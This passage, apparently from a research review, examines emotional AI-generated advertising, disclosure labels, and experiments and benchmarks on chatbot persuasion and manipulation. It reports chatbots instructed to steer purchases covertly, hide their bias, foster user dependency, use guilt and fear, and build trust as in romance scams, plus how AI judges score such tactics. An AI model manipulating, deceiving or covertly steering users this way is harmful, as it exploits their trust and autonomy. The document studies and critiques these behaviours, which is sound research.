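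Social media is no better a guide to what ordinary viewers felt, because counts of sentiment there disagree. Hello Warrant's blog post *Coca-Cola Leads 2025 Christmas Ads Conversation Despite Mixed Reception* cites a count in which 37% of the sentiment about the 2025 advertisement was positive. Marketing-Interactive reports another in which 93.8% of the discussion was neutral and 1.5% negative. People who post about an advertisement are also more likely than other viewers to have strong views about how the company made it.

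In November 2026, Coca-Cola dropped AI from its main Christmas advertisement, as Reason Why's *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026) reports. The new advertisement shows family and friends celebrating together. *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026) links the change to the backlash. If so, Coca-Cola responded to the complaints despite two perfect scores.

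### A heartfelt note from nobody

Coca-Cola's critics knew about the AI, while most of System1's panel either didn't know or didn't mention it. Colleen Kirk and Julian Givi's *The AI-Authorship Effect* (2025) isolates the effect of that knowledge, using written messages. In one scenario, described in Newswise's *Do customers perceive AI written communications as less authentic*, participants imagined buying a set of weights and then getting a note from the salesman saying their purchase had inspired him. Those who believed AI had written the note felt moral disgust, a sense that it violated their principles. They were less willing to recommend the store than those who believed the salesman had written it, and more inclined to buy elsewhere next time.

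Across seven preregistered experiments, Kirk and Givi found that this penalty shrank when the message was factual, when AI had only edited it, and when the AI signed it under its own name. Participants judged a human sender more harshly than an AI when they believed the sender had reused a message.

This pattern suggests that people mainly object to someone claiming a feeling he didn't have. A salesman who recycles his inspiration is pretending to be inspired, but nobody is pretending that when a chatbot signs its own note. If this interpretation is right, the disgust is a fairly sensible reaction to a small deceit and has less to do with prejudice against machines. But many of the measures were hypothetical, and people may be less offended by a real note that they glance at and delete.

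Other studies differ on how hard the penalty is to reduce. In 16 experiments with 27,000 people, Justin Berg and his co-authors found that readers valued creative writing less when they thought AI had produced it. Presenting the work as a collaboration or making the AI seem more human didn't reliably reduce the penalty, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. But in *More Than Saying "It's AI"*, Le, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that people liked an AI-made advertisement more when they thought it explained clearly what the AI had done. This supports clear disclosure over vague disclosure, but it doesn't show that advertisers do better by disclosing than by not disclosing.

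### Influencers with no one behind them

An AI influencer is a generated character that posts on social media and recommends products. Zheran Liu, Juan Mundel and Patricia Huddleston asked people about one they knew was artificial. Participants still responded to her "in relational terms", Liu says in Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers*. Those who liked and trusted her more also felt a stronger parasocial connection with her. The stronger that connection, the more willing people were to accept AI influencers and the more they intended to buy what she promoted.

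These are correlations, so the connection may have made people want the product, or people who already wanted it may have warmed to the character recommending it. Saying you intend to buy something doesn't commit you to buying it, and people abandon many such intentions when they see the price. The researchers measured immediate responses to an endorsement, so their results can't show what happens after a year of following the character.

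Research on TikTok's AI disclosures provides better evidence that viewers' connection to creators matters. According to Prolific's summary, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) analysed engagement after TikTok introduced the disclosures and ran six preregistered experiments. Disclosure reduced engagement mainly because viewers felt less connected to creators who seemed to have put in less effort. This is compatible with the Michigan State result because a label can weaken a connection without ending it.

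Mundel advises brands to give AI influencers stories that make them credible. This is probably good marketing, but it makes the ethical problem worse. A human influencer who praises a face cream may be lying, but she could at least have tried it, which an AI influencer cannot do. Its invented history makes it sound experienced but gives the buyer no information about the cream. Even when the influencer is labeled "AI", followers have to work out for themselves that "I use this every night" must be false.

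### Photographs of a past that never happened

Personalised nostalgic advertisements would invent details about the viewer's own past. Suppose a drinks company invites customers to upload an old family Christmas photograph and turns it into a short film, with the company's bottle added to the table. A customer might later remember the bottle as if it had really been there.

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 Americans 24 photographs for two minutes, had them play Pac-Man, and then showed them a second set. For the groups that saw edited pictures, the researchers had used AI to change 12 of the 24, for instance by altering a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. Some groups saw the pictures as five-second AI-generated videos. Everyone then answered questions about the originals, and the researchers counted each wrong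 answer as a false memory.

| What the group saw second | False memories, out of 12 | Confidence in them, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The original pictures | 2.27 | 4.54 |
| Videos made from the originals | 2.84 | 4.38 |
| Edited pictures | 3.77 | 5.03 |
| Videos made from edited pictures | 4.64 | 5.41 |

Edited videos doubled the number of false memories, and people felt more confident in them. Scepticism towards the media and familiarity with AI filters made no detectable difference. Every group saw a label marking the second set as enhanced, and people still made errors. Without an unlabelled group for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the label prevented some of them.

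"False memory" is a strong term for these mistakes. Participants saw two nearly identical sets of strangers' photographs within minutes, and some may have mixed up which detail belonged to which set. People know their own childhoods far better, but childhood photographs are often decades old, and few people can remember what was on the table. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which half the participants formed complete or partial false memories after seeing a fake photograph of their own childhood. That study also used three interviews with guided imagery, much more than an advertisement would involve.

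Nobody has yet tested whether a personalised film can give someone a false memory of a brand that then makes them buy it. The Bugs Bunny experiment makes the false memory plausible, since an ordinary printed advertisement raised people's confidence that they had met a character they could not have met. If such a memory also influences what people buy, the customer would be buying the drink partly because she wrongly believed her family "always had it". This is worse than the sloths in the snow, because the false belief is about her own life. The company could avoid most of the risk by animating only what is in the photograph and leaving its product out.

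### Suffering that no camera recorded

Charities have better reasons than drinks companies to stir people's emotions. An AI-generated picture of a hungry girl in a famine appeal may lead someone to pay for a real child's school meals. But a realistic picture also implies that the girl exists and that someone from the charity met her. The viewer's pity is an appropriate response to the famine, even though it rests partly on a false belief about the girl.

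Such pictures are common enough to have a name. *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025) calls them "poverty porn 2.0", after an older term for photographs that exploit suffering to raise money. *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped* (Benest, 2025) points out that stock-image sites sell them clearly marked as AI. The charities that buy them therefore know they are AI-generated, but donors know only if the charity tells them.

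AI-generated images can raise money for charity. During Ramadan in 2023, the British charity Charity Right ran Meta advertisements with a real photograph of a girl in Sudan and an AI version of the same scene. Abbas (2025), in *Charity Right*, reports that the two versions raised almost identical sums. This evidence is unusually useful because people gave actual money, but it comes from the charity's side and includes no figures. Abbas also says that the AI images were seen considerably more often, which is hard to reconcile with equal budgets and a similar cost per view. The charity revealed its use of AI only afterwards, when some people welcomed the savings and others called the practice dishonest.

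Donors seem less generous when they know beforehand that AI made a charity advertisement. Baek, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, found that disclosing the use of AI made charity advertisements less credible, which lowered people's intention to donate. They also describe a 2023 study by Arango, Singaraju and Niininen, in which knowing that AI had made an appeal reduced feelings the appeal was meant to produce, namely empathy and the guilt people expected to feel if they didn't give.

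The University of East Anglia published a study in March 2026 of 171 AI images from 17 organisations, including Amnesty International and WWF. Nearly 70% imitated photographs, and 85% carried a suitable label. Of more than 400 public comments on the campaigns, 80 discussed the humanitarian issue and 141 were about authenticity and the ethics of AI. Commenters aren't a sample of donors. Without a similar count of comments on campaigns that used ordinary photographs, it is also hard to know how much the use of AI distracted people from the cause.

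Generated images can also protect people. A survivor of abuse doesn't have to relive it for a photographer, and a child's face doesn't stay online for life. *Artificial authenticity* (2026), by Bond, the UK network of development charities, suggests moving away from photorealism towards illustration. That seems the best answer available, because a drawing of a hungry girl can still make someone sad about hunger, and nobody will mistake it for a photograph.

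### Does a label protect the viewer?

Disclosing the use of AI can reduce both clicks and trust. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) summarises experiments in which fully AI-generated advertisements raised click-through rates by up to 19% compared with advertisements made by human experts, but telling people that AI was used cut clicks by 31.5%. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, even when the disclosure was mandatory. Advertisers therefore have a commercial reason not to disclose AI use, and System1 calls Coca-Cola "wise not to mention AI" in its advertisement.

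It is less clear how much viewers benefit from AI labels. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a study of 2,610 people who received advice from a flattering chatbot. Telling them that it was an AI had no measurable effect on how they saw it. Stronger warnings made it seem less objective but did little to reduce its influence. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), labels on faces changed brain signals linked to judgement but not a signal linked to emotion. The researchers see this as a point in favour of labels, because they inform people without affecting their emotions. The result also suggests that a label may not weaken an advertisement's emotional pull, though a study of faces alone is a weak test of how people respond to advertisements.

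An advertiser has no right to clicks that depend on people not knowing an ad was made with AI, so losing those clicks doesn't by itself make disclosure unfair. Voluntary labelling is unfair because it mostly penalises advertisers who are open about using AI. Exner's results imply that a company can do best by using AI and making sure it doesn't show, while a competitor who labels the same picture loses customers. A rule that applied to everyone would remove that disadvantage. It might also shrink the penalty, since Kirk and Givi found a smaller one among people who thought most marketing was AI-written.

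Even labelling all AI-made content would protect viewers poorly if the labels disclosed only that AI was used. Viewers need to know what is false, such as that the hungry girl doesn't exist or that the bottle wasn't part of their own childhood Christmas. People also care why AI was used. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study by Li and Lu in which audiences responded better to generated news images when the publisher explained that it was protecting someone's privacy than when it cited costs, though they still placed more trust in organisations that used real photographs.

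## Do emotional appeals by AI persuade better than facts?

Researchers have tested persuasion by chatbots mainly on political opinions, where facts have worked better than moving stories. Advertisers, by contrast, use images of snow, sloths and hungry children because they expect feelings to persuade people better than arguments.

### Facts and political opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The simplest was "Be as persuasive as you can." Others told the model to use stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, a technique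 in which campaigners ask voters about their own experiences and listen without judging.

Of the eight instructions, telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than that simple instruction. Across all eight, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

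Those claims were often wrong. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. A factual appeal isn't necessarily more honest than an emotional one, and overwhelming someone with doubtful statistics is no better than making her sad about something true.

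Hause Lin and colleagues also found emotional appeals less persuasive than factual information in experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that Lin's team examined 27 strategies and found factual information among the best predictors of success. The models used emotional appeals less often.

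That comparison is slightly unfair to emotional appeals, because Lin's team told the models to be fact-based and did not randomly assign the 27 strategies. Their Canadian experiment is better evidence. According to Science in Poland, the model's persuasive effect there fell by more than half when the researchers barred it from citing facts and data.

*Just the Facts* (2026) found the same with conspiracy theories. The effect clearly weakened in only one of the variations it tested, where the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Conversations half as long, with a third fewer claims, worked about as well as full-length ones, which suggests that having some evidence matters more than having a lot.

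These experiments show that chatbots are much less able to change people's opinions when they don't use facts. The results don't rule out an added effect from emotional appeals, and the experiments covered subjects where facts are especially useful. A statistic can help someone decide what to think about a tax, but it is of little help in deciding whether to say goodnight to an AI companion.

### Getting people to act

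Facts lose their advantage when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on causes such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs. In the second of two experiments, talking with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

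That experiment compared eight strategies, including emotional activation, in which the model used vivid images, asked people to imagine someone else's situation, and stressed injustice. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, raising the share of people who signed by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies raised that share the most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act, at 21.2 points.

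Emotional activation did better than facts about the issue, but by less than five points, and it wasn't among the top three strategies. How far a strategy changed opinions had no detectable relationship to how many signatures it produced. A developer who measured only changes in opinion could therefore badly misjudge which strategies make people act.

The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but most of the signatures it gained came from people who did. Companion apps rarely need to convince a lonely user that company is worth having. They usually only need to get her to act on a wish she already has, so the signature results are probably a better guide to these apps than the opinion results. However, the actions studied required little of participants, and in the first experiment a persuasive conversation increased the average donation from their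 bonuses by just 8p.

### Does tailoring help?

Tailoring a chatbot's message to the listener appears to add little to its influence. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and sometimes details such as age and party. This added only 0.43 points to the effect on opinions, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

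Sandra Matz and colleagues reported a clearer benefit in 2024 from messages that ChatGPT wrote to match people's psychological profiles, such as their personality traits or political ideology. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people found matched messages significantly more persuasive than unmatched ones, and matched messages also had significantly more influence on outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate.

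Matz's participants read short advertisements, whereas Hackenburg's had a conversation and could raise objections. An advertisement of 100 to 200 words has only one chance to interest the reader, so its framing may matter a lot. A chatbot can adjust to what someone writes even if it knows nothing about them beforehand, so a profile adds less. Matz also relied partly on people's ratings of the messages, and people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds.

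The type of personal information may matter as well. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites an argument by Jacob Teeny and Matz that tailoring a message to someone's age or opinions does little if she doesn't consider them important to who she is, and that personality or moral values should work better. A bereavement is presumably important to almost anyone who has had one, but none of these experiments told a model that a participant's husband had died, so their results can't show how much a companion app would gain from using that information.

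### The sponsored books

The best experiment on commercial persuasion by chatbots did not involve grief or attachment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers picked a fifth of the displayed books at random to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

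Afterwards, participants said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The table's last column gives the average share of their answers that were right, scoring people who noticed no favouritism as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
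| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did not do detectably better than the search page. The near-tripling came from telling the chatbot to persuade. No group saw persuasive descriptions on an ordinary search page, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase required a conversation.

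The labels had little effect on choices. The 5.7-point reduction was not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points. The comparison is also slightly less reliable because the researchers tested the labelled chatbot in a separate study, a few weeks after the unlabelled one. But even with a 12-point reduction, the chatbot would still have steered far more people than the search page did. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may notice a label but not consider it when they judge the chatbot's advice.

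When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its persuasion, it steered fewer people, but its bias was harder to notice. Only 14.6% of participants in that group said they had noticed any. A company worried about complaints might accept lower sales in exchange for persuasion that fewer customers detect.

The chatbots in the persuasion groups almost always described sponsored books with superlatives and emotional wording, so the researchers couldn't tell whether this language helped. The best predictor of someone choosing a sponsored book was how much the chatbot hedged about the other books, for example by adding caveats. The next best was whether it gave those books short, flat descriptions. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves during each conversation, so the associations don't prove that hedging caused the choices. They do suggest that a reviewer who looks only for gushing praise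 would miss much of what the chatbots did to steer people.

The researchers let participants swap their chosen book for $1 to test how much they valued it. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion created genuine conviction. But participants may just as plausibly have been indifferent, since most preferred a dollar to a book priced at $2.99 or more, and steering people between two books they hardly want is easier than getting them to buy something.

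The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about five points in the three persuasion groups and by about one point in the search group. Most people who had kept a book still wanted it after learning how the chatbot had promoted it. The researchers couldn't deliver the e-books, so they paid participants the price in cash. They discovered the problem only after collecting the data, so it can't have influenced anyone's choice.

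This experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can steer purchases without any emotional bond, so a company that wants to sell more of one product than another may not need users to feel attached to the chatbot. Attachment could still matter when users have to spend their own money or when they would refuse the same request from a stranger.

### What changes once people trust the chatbot?

Friendliness on its own doesn't reliably make a chatbot more persuasive. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to set a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. Participants read experts' recommendation, then talked to an assistant that argued against it. Some versions of the assistant were warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and some used analogies drawn from the participant's job or hobbies.

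The plain, neutral assistant reduced participants' confidence in the experts the most. Warmth and tailoring each weakened this effect, although combining them restored some of it. Neither detectably changed people's decisions. In every version, most of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. However, a few emojis in a single session do not amount to attachment, and some people may have found the praise insincere.

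Longer use doesn't guarantee influence either. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 Americans use a general-purpose assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, raising the subject only when it fit naturally into a conversation.

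Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation (0.36). The effect was small partly because 40% of the group never encountered the argument. Those who did usually got a brief mention of it during a conversation about something else. The effect looked larger among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand (0.060 against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

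This result should reassure people who fear that a familiar chatbot can change their politics without their noticing, but it is less reassuring about companion apps. An app selling a subscription can make an offer whenever a user logs in, without waiting for them to mention a topic like the economy. Everyone in the experiment also had the same four weeks to get used to the assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how much familiarity added. Participants used the assistant to plan trips and check facts, and few people would mourn losing an assistant they used that way.

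*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a bond by simulating the trust-building stage of romance scams, when criminals befriend people before asking them for money. For a week, 22 volunteers each messaged one human and one AI, believing both were human. They trusted the AI more, and when each partner made a harmless request at the end, more volunteers complied with the AI's.

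The result suggests that an AI can build trust at least as well as a person with a few hours' training, and that people may act on that trust. It doesn't show that the trust caused them to comply. Both partners tried to build a relationship, so no group received the same request from a polite stranger. The two partners also asked for slightly different things, and 22 people is a very small sample. Unlike the participants, companion users know they are talking to software.

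### The experiment nobody has reported

Studies of persuasion and studies of attachment have used different participants. Hackenburg's participants discussed politics with a chatbot they had just started using, and Salvi's chose a free book. Kirk and colleagues created some attachment in their month-long trial, but haven't yet published their results on charitable giving. In the goodbye experiments, giving in took people only a minute or two. Few studies have tested whether an AI can persuade people who are attached to it to make a significant sacrifice.

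A decisive experiment would vary both the bond and the appeal. Researchers would randomly give people a warm or a reserved chatbot for at least a month. The chatbot would then ask them to spend their own money on the same product, using either facts about it or an appeal to the relationship. If *P* is the share of each group who buy, the extra influence that the bond gives to emotional appeals is:

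(*P*<sub>warm, emotional</sub> − *P*<sub>warm, factual</sub>) − (*P*<sub>reserved, emotional</sub> − *P*<sub>reserved, factual</sub>)

Suppose 40% buy when a warm chatbot appeals to the relationship and 30% buy in each of the other three groups. The bond would then have made the emotional appeal ten percentage points more effective. Detecting that effect reliably would take roughly 700 people in each group, or 2,800 in all. That is more people than Kirk and colleagues enrolled for a month, so the experiment would be expensive but possible. The researchers should also offer some useful products and some that are poor value, since a bond that leads people to buy only useful things would be much less worrying.

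The main obstacle is ethical, because researchers would have to encourage people to become attached to a chatbot and then use that attachment to get money from them. A refund might not undo the hurt of learning that a trusted companion had been part of a sales experiment. Ethics boards would also be most reluctant to include the people of most concern, such as the newly bereaved. Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress and asked them only to install a harmless app. Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes situations in their study of hidden incentives, and acknowledge that they may therefore have underestimated the effects of manipulation.

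In a milder version of the study, researchers could recruit adults who already use companion apps and offer them all something cheap, useful and fully refundable, randomising only whether the offer mentioned their relationship with the companion. This would probably understate what an unscrupulous company could achieve, but no one would have to form a new attachment for the study. Companies that test different sales messages on their users may already have better data. If the companies or a regulator gave them access, outside researchers could analyse those records without sending anyone another manipulative message.

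## What do existing tests of AI manipulation measure?

Companies rarely share their sales records, so outside researchers mostly test the models directly. Some read a model's replies to single prompts, and others have it talk to a simulated user. Both methods measure propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative tactics. To measure efficacy, or how much a model's messages change what people believe or do, researchers have to test the model on real people.

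### Replies to single prompts

*DarkBench* tested 14 models with 660 prompts written to draw out six dark patterns. Each model received each prompt once, and three AI models judged the replies. The pattern closest to attachment is "user retention", in which a chatbot tries to foster a friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what it is. The models did this 77% of the time on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

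Those rates don't show how often chatbots try to win users' affection in everyday conversation, because the prompts were designed to elicit this behavior. The differences between models are more informative, but all 14 models date from 2024 or earlier. The test also couldn't cover the private instructions that companies add to models in their products.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) focused on companionship in *INTIMA*. They selected 53 detailed Reddit posts about bonds with chatbots and sorted what users described into codes such as "love", "loneliness" and "grief". Three AI models then wrote prompts for each code, 368 in all. An AI judge labels each chatbot's replies to these prompts for behaviour that reinforces companionship, such as claiming feelings or presenting the chatbot as better than human company, and behaviour that maintains boundaries, such as suggesting that the user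 talk to someone they know.

A single reply can both reinforce a user's attachment and set a boundary. When a user wrote that the chatbot was the only one who truly understood them, OpenAI's o3-mini answered "I'm here anytime you need" but added that the user deserved care from the people around them. Reinforcing behaviour was much more common than boundary-setting in all four models tested.

INTIMA measures companionship, which isn't the same as manipulation. The retention strategies Kaffee and colleagues count include follow-up questions that prolong a chat. If Ruth, the widow in the earlier example, writes that the house is too quiet and a chatbot asks how she is sleeping, that reply alone usually isn't enough to tell whether the chatbot is keeping her online or asking what any friend would ask.

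Developers run similar tests. In October 2025, OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, which meant checking for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI's automated grading rated an updated GPT-5 as behaving as intended in 97% of a set of difficult conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined the right answers. The clinicians who reviewed replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the 97% score is less precise than it looks.

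### Conversations with simulated users

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, a fifth of them about emotional support. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, then exchanged four rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which played the user. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including flattery, emotional blackmail and fostering dependency.

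Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, significantly more than the other nine models. These four are among the most capable models tested, but GPT-5.4 scored lower despite ranking above three of them in general ability, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative.

The judge read the model's private reasoning as well as its replies. This is an advantage because a kind sentence can be honest or manipulative depending on why the model chose it. However, the researchers had instructed every model to write down how it would pursue its hidden goal, so almost anything warm it said next could look calculated. They also told the judge not to give zeros lightly, and that "one extra empathetic sentence" could be manipulation if the model had planned it.

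Human raters only partly agreed with the AI judge. Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the conversations, but they used the scale differently, and some gave totals ranging from 0 to 120. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, the correlation between human and AI scores was 0.459, so one set of scores accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. This is moderate evidence at best that the judge is reliable, though Yue and colleagues call it strong.

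They also report that more manipulation went with less resistance from the user, with a correlation of −0.89. This is very weak evidence about people, because the "user" was a language model instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the chatbot touched on a weakness, and the same judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance.

Their experiment with different instructions is more useful. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for fostering dependency rose by 0.70 points when they told it to pursue goals such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent, and fell by 1.41 when they told it to respect the user's autonomy. The same instructions made almost no difference to how well GPT-5.4's simulated users resisted. A company's instructions can therefore change how manipulative a model is, but much more for some models than others.

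*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies INTIMA's measures to longer conversations in which a simulated person gradually discloses more. Three AI judges rate the reply to each disclosure, and their ratings all differed from one another only about 1.6% of the time. But the judges are given only the disclosure and the reply. If a chatbot used something painful that the user had mentioned much earlier, the judges could not trace it to that earlier message.

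### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The largest test on people, by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, enrolled 10,101 adults in the UK, the US and India across nine studies. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. They recorded a preference, heard arguments for one side, and recorded their preference again. They could then spend some of their bonus payment on that preference, for example by donating to a campaign or buying a trial of the supplement.

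A third of the participants read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. For half of these participants, the researchers told the model to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative cues. The eight cues included appeals to guilt, exaggerated fears, false urgency, and turning the participant against some other group. For the other half, they gave the model only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

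An AI judge searched the policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when the model was given only the goal of persuading the other person. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups were the most common.

The researchers also ran the policy discussions with simulated participants, and the rates roughly doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated people behave, but they were also freer to prompt the model aggressively when no real person was reading its replies. Either explanation is a reason not to treat CogManip's scores as forecasts of how models treat customers.

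The table shows how many of the participants who initially opposed the position they heard ended up supporting it, and how many of all participants committed money. The percentages come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Domain and outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
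| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective in finance, where talking to it nearly doubled the share of people who changed sides. This may have little to do with manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation helped people understand the technical details, which a set of cards can't do. The cards were also unusually persuasive in the health studies, where the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups, so it was harder for the AI to outperform them.

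Results also differed by country. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more willing than British or American participants to commit money, but less likely to become more convinced of a view they already held. A company that tests a model only on Americans could therefore misjudge how it will affect people elsewhere.

### More tactics, but not more success

In the policy studies, Gemini gave manipulative replies more than three times as often when it was told to manipulate people. Despite the extra guilt and fear, the instruction made no detectable difference to how many people changed sides, became more convinced, signed a petition or donated. Gemini changed more minds than the cards did, with or without the instruction.

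The pattern was less clear in finance and health. In finance, the instruction to manipulate strengthened existing preferences but didn't significantly affect how many people changed sides or invested their bonus. In health, it raised the share who changed sides from 41% to 55%. Manipulation could explain that increase, but the researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the judge's accuracy. Participants in the health studies also found the model more knowledgeable and less repetitive when it had instructions to manipulate, so it may have argued better. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't *consistently* predict efficacy, which is weaker than saying that manipulation doesn't work.

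Results for individual cues were also mixed. People were less likely to change their beliefs if their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to if the conversations contained attacks on other groups or attempts to make them distrust the people and institutions around them. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. These are correlations, and the causation could be reversed. For example, a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting its arguments.

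Tactics and outcomes are only weakly linked, so neither measurement can replace the other. A developer who measured only changes of mind would pass a model that guilt-trips users without persuading them, even though the attempt is a process harm. The efficacy figures also count both people who were manipulated and people who were persuaded by a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call this measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

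Google DeepMind uses these methods to assess its own models, including Gemini 3 Pro. According to King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. A companion app that makes lonely users feel guilty about logging off could do considerable damage and still fall well below this threshold.

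### Predicting a change of mind

*The Hidden Puppet Master*, by Shen and colleagues, tested whether software could predict from a transcript how much someone's beliefs would change. If it could, developers wouldn't need thousands of participants for every new model. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user dependent or selling something, while others had a benign incentive or none.

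Shen and colleagues first scored the conversations with nine measures drawn from earlier work on manipulation and persuasion. Only one, a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was, correlated significantly with the size of the change in belief, and that correlation was weak (0.14).

They then asked four language models to predict each person's second rating from the transcript and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, which is clearly better than chance, but the practical improvement was small. Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, so always predicting no change would give an average error of that size. The best model's average error was about 14 points, and the worst's was nearly 17. Giving the models each person's demographics and personality scores didn't reliably help.

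This study comes closest to the concerns about companion apps, because one of its topics was "I feel lonely and like I have no one to talk to." For that topic, participants rated their belief that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. People could come to agree with this for good reasons, or become dependent on a chatbot without changing their rating. They also gave the rating straight after the conversation, before any dependence had time to develop.

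### How reliable are automated judges?

All the propensity scores rely on AI judges, since tens of thousands of replies are too many to read by hand. Google DeepMind's judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples of the eight cues. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human raters only 57% of the time.

The human labels may not have been a better standard. In a small comparison on the hard cases, experts' labels agreed slightly with the judge's (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and not at all with laypeople's (−0.05). When experts and laypeople can't agree on whether a sentence is a guilt trip, the judge can't really be made more accurate until someone defines the term more precisely.

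Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, measured judges' errors on ten kinds of hidden influence, including emotional manipulation. They used small models to generate about 400 exchanges for each kind, half of them manipulative. The judges had to classify each exchange, either with a description of the kind of manipulation to look for or with only a general instruction to look for manipulation. These are the results of four judges for emotional manipulation:

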